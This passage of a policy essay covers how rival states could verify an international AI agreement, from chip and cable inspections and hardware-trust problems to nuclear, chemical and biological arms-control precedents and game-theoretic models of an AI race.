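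Access to the cables could also help. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while a chatbot's answers are only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips, for example in sets of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry answers to customers but not the data needed for a large training run across many groups. Inspectors could check the connections without seeing any code. This would give them good evidence that B wasn't using those chips for a large training run, but it wouldn't show which model the chips were running.

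The more secret the information state A wants, the harder it is politically for state B to grant the access needed. Counting chips reveals little that a rival could use. But to find out which model B is running, inspectors would have to examine its data or re-run some of its work in a facility that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Their argument is therefore a good reason to start inspecting chips and cables early, but it doesn't remove the need for the sealed facility.

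### What the 2026 pilots have shown so far

Amodo is building a pilot recomputation system, with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It is also working on power measurements, hashing network data and ways to prove that a computer's memory has been wiped. Amodo supplied the equipment for *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026), which studies whether the electric current a chip draws can confirm what its owner says it is doing. One set of recordings made on an H200 includes training hidden inside work that the owner would declare as inference, the kind of cheating a sensor would have to detect.

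The start-up Lucid Computing is concentrating on testing its monitoring equipment against attacks. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes fitting the equipment to two servers, with eight H100s each, at a government-funded research institute. The equipment is supposed to confirm where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model they have loaded. The institute's team will try to defeat it with tests that Lucid doesn't see in advance, and the results will be public even if the equipment fails. This is a good design because a company testing its own product would have reasons to go easy on it.

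Lucid has published targets for this 18-month project but no results yet. One target is to estimate the chips' computing from their power use to within 10%. That would help detect gross violations, but it is far coarser than the sampling calculation. A 10% metering error on a cluster of 100,000 chips could, in the worst case, hide the work of 10,000 chips. A's random checks might find a breach in 0.1% of the recorded work while a much larger amount went unrecorded.

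The pilot also has only 16 chips, the most that MIRI's draft agreement would let anyone keep without monitoring. Lucid says that nobody has worked out how to expand from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". Another Lucid test site, in Sunnyvale, California, offers researchers free access to a working data centre, but the company's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* describes one cabinet there and doesn't guarantee any AI chips.

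According to Lucid Computing's summary of Amodo's progress grades, the algorithms for recomputation have advanced considerably. Work on physical security, on securing the computers that do the re-running and on making sure that taps are properly installed is not on track, and nobody has begun attacking a recomputation system to find its weaknesses. The network tap that Cankaya and colleagues designed also needs testing on real hardware. Their simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, compared with 100 gigabits for a typical link at the edge of a data centre. They cite existing equipment that runs at such speeds, and expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, which a single company or foundation could pay for without waiting for a treaty.

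### Who makes the equipment

Checks meant to make up for a lack of trust can create new suspicions, because each side will be wary of equipment the other supplies. Inspecting the equipment doesn't remove the suspicion, since nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. Cankaya cites researchers who showed that a saboteur at the factory could alter a chip without adding any parts, in a way nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

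China's dispute with Nvidia shows how quickly suspicions about chips can become political. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. American legislators had recently proposed that exported AI chips be able to report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so its complaint is weak evidence that anything was wrong with the H20. But Chinese officials could still regard a feature that reports a chip's location to Washington as a spying device, even if American officials see it as a verification tool.

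Some proposals go further and would have a chip stop working unless it regularly received a licence. This would help enforce an agreement, but it would also let whoever issued the licences shut down a rival's data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. They also describe a milder version in which B issues its own licences and A can see which ones B has granted but can't switch anything off.

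Cankaya proposes not sharing complicated chips at all. Each side would trust only its own computers and use them to check the other's. The two sides would need to jointly inspect only a few simple parts, such as an optical splitter, which is essentially two glass fibres fused so that light from one enters both. A splitter on the cable that carries hashes to A gives B an identical copy of every message. B can recalculate the hashes from its own data and confirm that nothing else is leaving. When the equipment needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two so that neither side controls the result.

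This is a better foundation than asking China to trust an American chip or the United States to trust a Chinese one. It still depends on guards, cameras and inspections to make sure every cable goes through a tap and nobody swaps the parts later. Harack and colleagues suggest that the two countries could also make simple monitoring devices together in factories that use older, less secret technology.

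Inspectors could also leak secrets. In nuclear arms control, the host country's representatives accompany them continuously, and Baker and colleagues propose the same for data centres. Cankaya would use teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another, and would automate as much of the checking as possible so that few people need to enter. Computers in the sealed facility could also leak information by using fault reports as signals. Each fault would carry very little information, so the two sides could agree on how many to tolerate before they investigate.

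Military data centres would be the hardest to open to inspectors. Harack and colleagues want researchers to study data centres built inside shipping containers, which inspectors could examine before an army moved them to a secret location. The army could then keep its sites hidden, but the inspecting state would need a way to know that nobody had opened the containers after the inspection.

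## What nuclear and chemical arms control shows

In July 1988, American inspectors began on-site monitoring of a Soviet factory that was still producing nuclear missiles, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket plant in Utah. If rivals can check each other before they trust each other, governments worried about AI could build verification tools now, even if their relations are poor. The precedent is less encouraging if the inspections began only because relations had already improved.

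### The INF Treaty

According to the US State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987), the United States and the Soviet Union had three years to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The main difficulty was telling banned missiles from permitted ones. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the permitted SS-25, which had a similar first stage and travelled in a similar canister. Inspectors could distinguish them by the second stage, which was 2.87 metres long in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres in the SS-25, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

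Up to 30 Americans could live beside the plant for as long as 13 years and watch its gates day and night, but they couldn't go in. They could weigh and measure any railcar large enough to carry an SS-20, and scan it for the length and diameter of the missile inside. Eight times a year they could have a canister opened. These checks showed that an SS-25 wasn't an SS-20 while keeping most of its design secret. At the privately owned plant in Utah, American escorts went everywhere with the Soviet inspectors. The general in charge said this was "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more".

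The arrangement nearly broke down in March 1990. Soviet officials objected to the American scanner, including its X-ray safety procedures, and sent three missiles out of the plant without letting the inspectors scan them. The US Secretary of State protested, and experts from both countries spent five days at Votkinsk. The Federation of American Scientists reports that by the end of the month the two sides had agreed on changes and the scanner was running. Meanwhile, the inspectors had measured the railcars by hand and looked inside one canister, so they had some check on the shipments even without the scanner.

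Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the US government's International Information Programs. The right to inspect ended in May 2001, after which each side relied on its own satellites and intelligence. In 2014 the United States concluded that Russia had developed a banned cruise missile, as the Congressional Research Service (2019) recounts. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019. Inspectors at the Votkinsk missile factory might have missed this missile even if they had stayed, because their job was to look for SS-20s leaving that one site.

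### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves that reached stations abroad. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), written by two critics of American testing policy, explains how this method produced false alarms. Hot rock under the Nevada test site weakens seismic waves, so a formula based on Nevada tests exaggerates explosions elsewhere. The formula put an 80-kiloton American explosion in Alaska at 300 kilotons. The US government corrected its estimates of Soviet tests by only about half as much as the data suggested, and during the 1980s it repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

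President Reagan wanted a different method, CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which it shortens indicates the size of the explosion. The Soviet government preferred seismic measurements, so the two governments agreed to test both methods. In August and September 1988, each side measured an explosion at the other's test site. Because the cable had its own hole, the visitors didn't have to examine the bomb, but they needed to know exactly where it was. An error of one metre could change the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

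At the first test, in Nevada, CORRTEX measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while the Soviet seismic estimate was 140 kilotons. The State Department maintained that the test had complied, and the apparent violation was probably a measurement error. The US Senate approved the treaty 98 to 0 in September 1990, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Joint Verification Experiments*, and it entered into force that December.

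Some participants thought the human contact mattered more than the measurements. Evgeny Avrorin, a Soviet weapons scientist, recalled that the two teams had built trust step by step. But the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* also describes the project as a product of the thaw that followed Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power. Private American scientists had helped prepare for it by setting up monitoring stations with the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

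### International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards

States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty promise not to make them, and the IAEA checks that they aren't diverting nuclear material. Its inspectors visit declared sites and leave cameras and seals behind. The agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*

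An agreement can protect military secrets by keeping inspectors away from certain places. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives (Coe and Vaynman 2019, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*).

An Iranian opposition group, not the inspectors, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. The inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) traces what followed. Sanctions led to the 2015 nuclear deal, which the United States left in 2018. Iran continued to comply at first, then reduced its cooperation in stages, and in June 2022 it removed the monitoring equipment installed under the deal.

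After Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear facilities in June 2025, Iran suspended all cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It later let inspectors back into undamaged sites, but in February 2026 it told the agency that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections legally untenable (IAEA, 2026). The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) reports that the agency stopped verification in Iran after 28 February and can't establish how much enriched uranium the country has or where it is. This shows how quickly outsiders can lose track of material they had spent years counting, though it doesn't prove that Iran is building a bomb.

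### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans countries from making, keeping or using chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects its 193 members and oversees the destruction of their stockpiles. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection, which begins at short notice and can't be refused by the accused state. If the accused state thinks the request is an attempt to learn its secrets, the inspection can be stopped only if three quarters of the organisation's executive council vote to do so within 12 hours.

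The OPCW found that Syria had continued to use chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and suspended some of its rights in 2021. Russia protected Syria at the UN Security Council, so the finding had little further effect. The United States later accused Russian forces of using chemical weapons in Ukraine. The OPCW considered the evidence "insufficiently substantiated" and did not inspect. The convention remains in force, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that countries tend not to request challenge inspections, its strongest inspection right, when the suspect has a powerful protector.

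### A ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a secret programme called Biopreparat from 1973 to 1991. More than 50,000 people worked on it, producing large quantities of anthrax and smallpox, some of it for delivery by intercontinental missile. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its scientists defected in 1989 and another in 1992. From 1987 the convention's members were supposed to exchange annual reports on their laboratories, but this confidence-building measure didn't expose the programme either.

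The United States rejected a proposed inspection system in 2001 partly because a state could still have hidden work at sites it did not have to declare. Even so, the prospect of inspections seems to have worried states that were cheating. The journalist David Hoffman, commenting on the Arms Control Wonk article, recalls Soviet officials who feared that inspections for chemical weapons would uncover their biological weapons.

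Biopreparat also suggests that staff may not reveal a secret AI project. It stayed largely hidden for 16 years despite having more than 50,000 employees, about 40 times as many people as Google credited for Gemini.

### Did trust or verification come first?

The superpowers began inspections before they trusted each other. According to Coe and Vaynman, the Soviet Union let inspectors in partly because its political leaders concluded that inspections would embarrass the armed forces without weakening the country. A government can make that judgement about risk while still distrusting its rival, though Gorbachev's thaw probably made it easier.

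More trust may later have led to fewer checks. The first START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons allowed permanent monitoring at certain missile plants, but its successor, New START, did not. Wasil and colleagues suggest that the monitoring was dropped because it was expensive and relations had improved. Russia then halted the remaining inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the next year, citing Western support for Ukraine. So even if states can begin verification without much trust, they may end it when relations collapse.

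### Why states refuse inspections

Coe and Vaynman argue that the main obstacle to arms control is what inspectors learn along the way:

1. Weapons are expensive, so two rivals could both gain from a deal that limited them.
2. Fear of secret cheating can't by itself explain why they don't make one, because each could let the other look.
3. But inspectors may also learn where a country is weak or what to bomb.
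4. A deal therefore needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal.
5. If deterring cheating takes more inspection than the host can safely allow, there will be no deal.

Their model shows how much inspection it takes to deter cheating. Suppose state B has promised state A not to build a weapon. A secret attempt has a chance λ of succeeding in any one period, and success becomes obvious at once. If the attempt hasn't succeeded, A detects it with probability τ. Let k be the cost of the attempt, G what B gains from the weapon compared with being punished, and S the most that A can offer B for complying. Ignoring the discount for future payoffs, B will comply if

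[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

With the made-up values S = 10, G = 50 and k = 1, A needs at least a 33% chance of detecting a secret attempt that has a 10% chance of success. If the chance of success doubles to 20% and nothing else changes, A needs about an 88% chance of detecting it. A technology that lets a cheat succeed quickly therefore requires much closer inspection.

Under the theory, states can reach an agreement without inspectors if they can see enough from outside, or with inspectors if the visits reveal little that an enemy could use. Coe and Vaynman test this against history.

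| Case | What rivals could see from outside | What inspections might have revealed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large warships between the world wars | Construction, which took years and was hard to hide | Inspections weren't necessary | Limits without inspectors |
| Aircraft and armies in the same period | Too little, since civilian factories could switch to making bombers | How poorly prepared Britain was | No limits |
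| INF talks, 1980–83 | Too little, since mobile launchers could move at night | Secrets at almost any missile-related site | No agreement |
| INF talks, 1985–87 | Still too little | Much less, because inspectors would monitor one plant with a narrow sensor | Agreement with inspectors |
| Iraq, 1990–2003 | Too little, since Iraq had hidden earlier programmes | How Saddam Hussein protected himself | No lasting agreement, then war |

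Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. It still obstructed inspectors at Saddam's palaces and at the office that handled his personal security, because the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman think full inspections would have prevented the war, though no one can know this. The case does show that a state with no forbidden weapons may still have good reason to keep inspectors out.

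They identify three things that would make agreement easier: a third party that both sides trust to reveal only whether a state is complying, better ways to monitor from a distance, and more open societies. In their model, if inspection reveals nothing an enemy could use besides whether the state is complying, a deal is possible however tempting it is to cheat. This is a strong reason to develop checks on AI that report only "pass" or "fail".

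The theory applies less to governments that don't want a limit at all. Van der Vink and Paine believe the Reagan and Bush administrations used doubts about seismic monitoring to delay a complete test ban, which they opposed for other reasons, so better instruments wouldn't have changed their minds. Coe and Vaynman also assume that A never mistakes compliance for cheating, although they acknowledge that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder. The American charges about Soviet tests show how long such mistakes can last.

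### How well the comparison fits AI

AI is easiest to compare with nuclear technology where it depends on large sites. Coe and Vaynman expect a ban on producing nuclear explosive material to be easier to verify than a ban on turning it into bombs. Production needs a few big plants and takes time, while a small team could build the bombs quickly at one of many military bases. Training a frontier model on tens of thousands of chips is more like producing the material. Finding a better algorithm, or running a stolen model on a modest number of chips, is more like building bombs.

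The United States and the Soviet Union permanently eliminated 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty, but an AI developer can delete a model's weights in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere. An agreement can therefore control chips more reliably than finished models, because chips can't be copied like files. But misuse of chips is harder to detect than misuse of uranium. Uranium needs further enrichment before it is suitable for a bomb, and inspectors can monitor that process, whereas a chip needs only different software to start forbidden training.

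Private ownership doesn't rule out inspections, since Soviet inspectors worked at a private plant in Utah. But inspections of companies can expose commercial secrets as well as military ones, and concern about commercial secrets was another reason the United States rejected inspections for biological weapons. Coe and Vaynman's account implies that civilian firms with no part in national security should be safer to inspect than army bases. AI companies lose that advantage as they take on more classified military work.

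**Dual use.** Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast sarin, a nerve agent with no civilian use, with a cluster of chips that can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Inspectors can test for sarin, but deciding whether a model is dangerous takes judgement. Military aircraft between the world wars are a closer parallel to AI than chemical weapons are, and attempts to limit them failed.

Arms control can be slow compared with AI development. The inspection rules for chemical weapons have barely changed since 1997, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that new AI capabilities appear every 6 to 24 months. The scanner at Votkinsk came into use 21 months after the INF Treaty took effect, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty entered into force 16 years after it was signed.

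**Fear of attack.** Iran's experience also counts against Hendrycks and Khoja's view that fear of sabotage would lead governments to accept AI inspections. Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that this fear could make governments less willing to accept them, because a list of data centres is more dangerous in the hands of a state that has threatened to attack them. Sanctions helped bring Iran into the 2015 deal, so pressure can work, but military strikes were followed by less access for inspectors.

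### Lessons for an AI agreement

Wasil and colleagues studied the IAEA, the START treaties, the chemical and biological weapons conventions and the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which countries coordinate export controls. They conclude that an AI agreement will probably need strong verification, and that how much intrusion states accept will depend on how dangerous they think AI is. They also recommend hiring technical staff who can keep up with the field and offering members benefits, such as help with safe uses of AI. Hiring those staff would be difficult because AI companies pay much more. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

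Leading states will also want a say in how the agreement works. The IAEA reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for countries with advanced nuclear technology and fills the rest by election, with attention to regional balance. A similar board for AI could guarantee seats to the United States and China. If it decided by consensus, each of them would have a veto. Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia has used consensus to block updates to the Wassenaar export lists. An agreement between only two countries avoids deadlock among many members, but it can collapse over an unrelated dispute, as New START did over Ukraine.

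The choice between a two-party agreement and one with many members also affects who inspects. In a database of 33 treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that countries inspected each other directly under 95% of the mechanisms in two-party agreements, while agreements with many members used international inspectors in 47% of cases. These figures show what states chose and don't measure what worked best, but a hundred countries would clearly find it hard to arrange inspections of one another.

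Enforcement is the weakest part of the record. The IAEA and the OPCW can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia each have a veto. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no country would have to make an accusation. This might have helped in cases where nobody wanted to accuse a powerful state or its ally. It would also make inspectors depend on their instruments, which can be wrong. In Nevada in 1988, the instrument the United States preferred registered an American violation that probably hadn't happened.

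## When restraint is rational for competing countries

Arms control shows that rivals can check each other's compliance, but they will do so only if each prefers a deal to a race. Game theorists model such choices by giving each outcome a payoff, a number for how much a player values it. People who disagree about whether states A and B could both hold back dangerous AI work often have different games in mind, and those games can differ in only one payoff.

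| What the two states do | A's payoff in the assurance game | A's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both restrain | 4 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| A restrains and B races | 0 | 0 |
| A races and B restrains | 3 | 5 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing whatever B does. A gets 5 instead of 4 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if B races. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and each gets 2, although each would have gotten 4 if both had held back.

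In the assurance game, also known as the stag hunt, country A does best by copying country B. If B restrains, A prefers restraint (a payoff of 4) to racing (3), perhaps because a lead isn't worth the extra risk of losing control of its own AI. Mutual restraint is stable once both sides expect it, but mutual racing is stable too, because neither side wants to restrain alone.

Anyone who slows down alone risks defeat in both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game. Axios cited that risk when it called the AI race a classic prisoner's dilemma, but the games differ in whether A would race even if it were sure that B had stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked nearly the same question at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, when an interviewer wanted to know whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every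 competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. Their answers fit the assurance game, but they are weak evidence for it, because someone in a prisoner's dilemma also wants rivals to stop and so has reason to give the same answer.

### How much trust restraint requires

Let p be the probability A assigns to B restraining itself. Let d be the chance that a state notices the other's breach in time to match it. If it does, both end up racing and each get a payoff of 2.

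If A restrains, it gets 4 when B restrains too. When B races, A gets 2 if it notices in time and 0 if it doesn't. On average, A can expect

4p + 2d(1 − p)

If A races against a B that meant to restrain, B catches up with probability d and A gets 2. Otherwise A gets the payoff for racing alone, t, which is 3 or 5 depending on the game. If B was racing anyway, A gets 2. On average, that comes to

p[2d + t(1 − d)] + 2(1 − p)

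Restraint pays when the first expression is at least as large as the second. In the assurance game, where t = 3, this requires

p ≥ 2(1 − d)/(3 − d)

In the prisoner's dilemma, where t = 5, it requires

p ≥ 2(1 − d)/(1 + d)

| Chance of noticing a breach in time (d) | Trust needed in the assurance game (p) | Trust needed in the prisoner's dilemma (p) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.67 | Impossible |
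| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured what governments would gain or lose. But verification reduces the trust needed for any payoffs ranked in the same order. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust alone never suffices, because A would gain by racing even against a rival it trusted completely. With these payoffs, even complete trust isn't enough unless d is at least one third.

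When d is 0.9, it hardly matters which game the states are in. A government that can't tell whether its rival would exploit a pause can therefore make the question less important by getting better at detecting breaches. If B knows that A would notice a breach, B also has less reason to commit one, so A can reasonably raise its estimate of p.

However, d depends on the speed of the technology as well as the skill of the inspectors, because a secret project could win the race before inspectors found it.

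### What models of an AI race add

The calculation above treats restraint as a yes-or-no choice, but in practice developers choose how many precautions to take, and how far ahead they are may affect that choice. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team randomly receives a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and otherwise causes a disaster.

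A team gets 1 for its own success, 0 for a disaster and 1 − e for a rival's success. The number e stands for enmity. When it is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A higher μ means that winning depends more on skill and less on skimping on safety. With μ set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
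| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, less enmity makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. Surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities can also make it more dangerous, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. If enmity (e) is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3, it chooses a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. Teams that know no one's capability, not even their own, are always at least as safe as teams that have some of this information. At low enmity and low μ, however, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

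This result doesn't count against letting rivals check whether promises are being kept, because the teams in the model learn only about each other's capabilities. They can't make an agreement or respond to a breach, so nothing in the model corresponds to d. The result gives states another reason to prefer checks that report only "pass" or "fail", since these don't reveal how close a rival is to overtaking them. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

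Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, add a shared cost and work out when it changes the game. Two countries each choose normal or accelerated development. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x. Let V be how much better it is to come first than second, and c the shared cost if either country accelerates. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

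(0.5 − x) × V > c

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival doesn't. If V is 8 and x is 0.25, the gain is 2, so a shared loss above 2 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding cumulative shared risks to a race could create conditions for cooperation.

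Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which the countries choose again each round until one develops AGI. Each can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates even once. The threat works best when AGI is probably many rounds away and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. As AGI gets closer, the countries have less future cooperation to lose, so restraint may become harder when it matters most. The threat also requires that each country can see what the other has done.

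A leader who thinks only about the next budget might not notice the dilemma, because the benefit of mutual restraint may appear only over the whole race. In the game used for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players get 2 each per round, while two safe players get only 1 each. Over the whole race, however, two safe players can expect 59 each, while two unsafe players can each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Safe play is therefore better for both if the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%. In the experiment, falling behind also led players to develop less safely, which suggests that a state trying to stay well ahead could make its rival more reckless.

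### When faster detection helps and when it doesn't

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find a case in which better monitoring does harm. Two firms advance a technology that could cause a disaster and ruin them both. Each can stop, but only permanently, and its rival learns that it has stopped only after a delay. Each suspects that the other may be a firm that never stops. If they trust each other too little, both race until disaster strikes.

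In one of their examples, each firm sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is the kind that would stop. The two can still stop at the same time if news that a rival has stopped takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. If the average delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3, each firm would rather wait until it sees the other stop, so neither does. Below about 0.56, stopping first and relying on the other to follow becomes worthwhile. Improving the monitoring only enough to bring the delay from above 2.3 into the middle range would therefore leave these firms worse off.

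A real agreement could reduce this problem by having both sides slow down in small steps and confirm each step before taking the next. Each side would need to be able to resume if the other cheated, which the firms in this model cannot do.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down, pause and resume whenever they like. Safety research advances at a steady speed, and the danger begins when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of it. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high enough, permanent racing is no longer stable, because the leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. At levels of danger in between, the firms might either race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects the other to do.

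Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. Suppose a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 with its own capabilities and shrink at a rate of 1 with its rival's. If safety research moves at half the top speed of AI development, pacing becomes possible when the effective rate of disaster reaches 0.5, and permanent racing stops being stable above 1. If safety research moves at nine tenths of the top speed, these thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Spending on safety research could therefore help rivals cooperate, even though they learn nothing from it about each other's intentions.

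When the danger is in the middle range, a firm that can develop a model in secret for long enough will gain more from the lead than it loses in the race that follows. The firms can therefore keep pacing only if each learns about the other's internal models soon enough, which is a good reason to extend monitoring to unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh modelled profit-seeking firms but think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

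### The security dilemma and costly signals

Two states that prefer mutual restraint can still end up racing. *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes how measures that make one state more secure tend to make others less secure. AI that can find security flaws is an example. According to Axios, Anthropic revealed in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had learned to find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. The US government could use such a model to repair its own networks, but Chinese officials might see it as a tool for breaking into Chinese networks and want one too, which would alarm US officials.

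Jervis argues that cooperation is more likely when being exploited does little harm and when defence has the advantage over attack. In the assurance game above, if better-defended networks raised A's payoff for restraining alone from 0 to 1, A would need to be only 50% confident that B would restrain itself, instead of 67%, even with no chance of detecting a breach.

*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) explains how states can also try to reassure each other with costly signals, which are actions that an untrustworthy state would be less willing to take. Suppose A doesn't know whether B has the payoffs of the assurance game, which would make it trustworthy, or those of the prisoner's dilemma. A couldn't tell from a promise of restraint, because B would make that promise in either case.

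B might instead pause its largest training run for three months before A has agreed to anything. This would be a large sacrifice, but A might still learn little about whether B is trustworthy. If the pause persuades A to restrain itself, a trustworthy B's payoff rises from 2 to 4, while an untrustworthy B's rises from 2 to 5 because it will later race in secret. If both would lose the same amount by pausing, the untrustworthy B has more reason to do it.

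A signal works better if an untrustworthy B loses more by sending it. For example, B could let A's engineers install permanent monitors in its biggest data centre. Suppose a trustworthy B loses 1 because the monitors expose some of its secrets. An untrustworthy B might lose 4, because it could no longer use the building for its secret project. If A responded with restraint, the trustworthy B would end up with 3, more than the 2 it gets from a race. The untrustworthy B would end up with 1, so it would rather keep the monitors out.

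Kydd's main result is that reassurance can work if trustworthy states are willing to risk more for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones. His historical example is Mikhail Gorbachev. The INF Treaty was arguably a signal of Soviet trustworthiness, since the Soviet Union gave up far more missiles than the United States did.

Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for its predictions about the direction in which signals affect cooperation. However, governments have much more to lose than people in a laboratory, and they may refuse to send a good signal for innocent reasons, as Iraq's obstruction of inspectors showed. A therefore learns something valuable if B lets the monitors in, but can't be sure that B means to cheat if it refuses.

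### Which game the AI race resembles

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, each country values its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that slows down alone always feels less secure. But the formula has no term for a disaster that hurts both countries. The result therefore depends on an assumption about what leaders care about, and it would not hold if they were sufficiently afraid of losing control of AI.

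How afraid they would have to be is the subject of *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong. Let q be the probability that building superintelligence ends in disaster, W the value of winning and D the harm from disaster, and count a mutual pause as zero. If B pauses, A gains by building only when (1 − q)W is greater than qD. The prisoner's dilemma therefore becomes an assurance game when q rises above

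W/(W + D)

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk of disaster is enough to make restraint rational. If disaster is only as bad as winning is good, the risk must exceed 50%. The harm of losing to B doesn't affect these thresholds, because B can't win while it is paused.

That is a useful correction to the idea that fear of losing makes restraint irrational. But it assumes that the pause lasts, and a leader might value winning more than the post supposes. One reader pointed out that leaders could hope for superintelligence to save them from ageing and death, in which case W might be enormous for them.

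Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions usually used to justify racing to superintelligence also count against it. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, a race risks war between great powers as well as loss of control over the AI. They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which cooperation is the better strategy. But a decisive advantage would also make it more tempting to race against a rival that had stopped, so their conclusion depends on the danger of racing growing faster than the benefit of winning.

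Countries may also face more than one game. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Two countries could therefore find it easier to agree on how to contain a dangerous model than on whether to build it.

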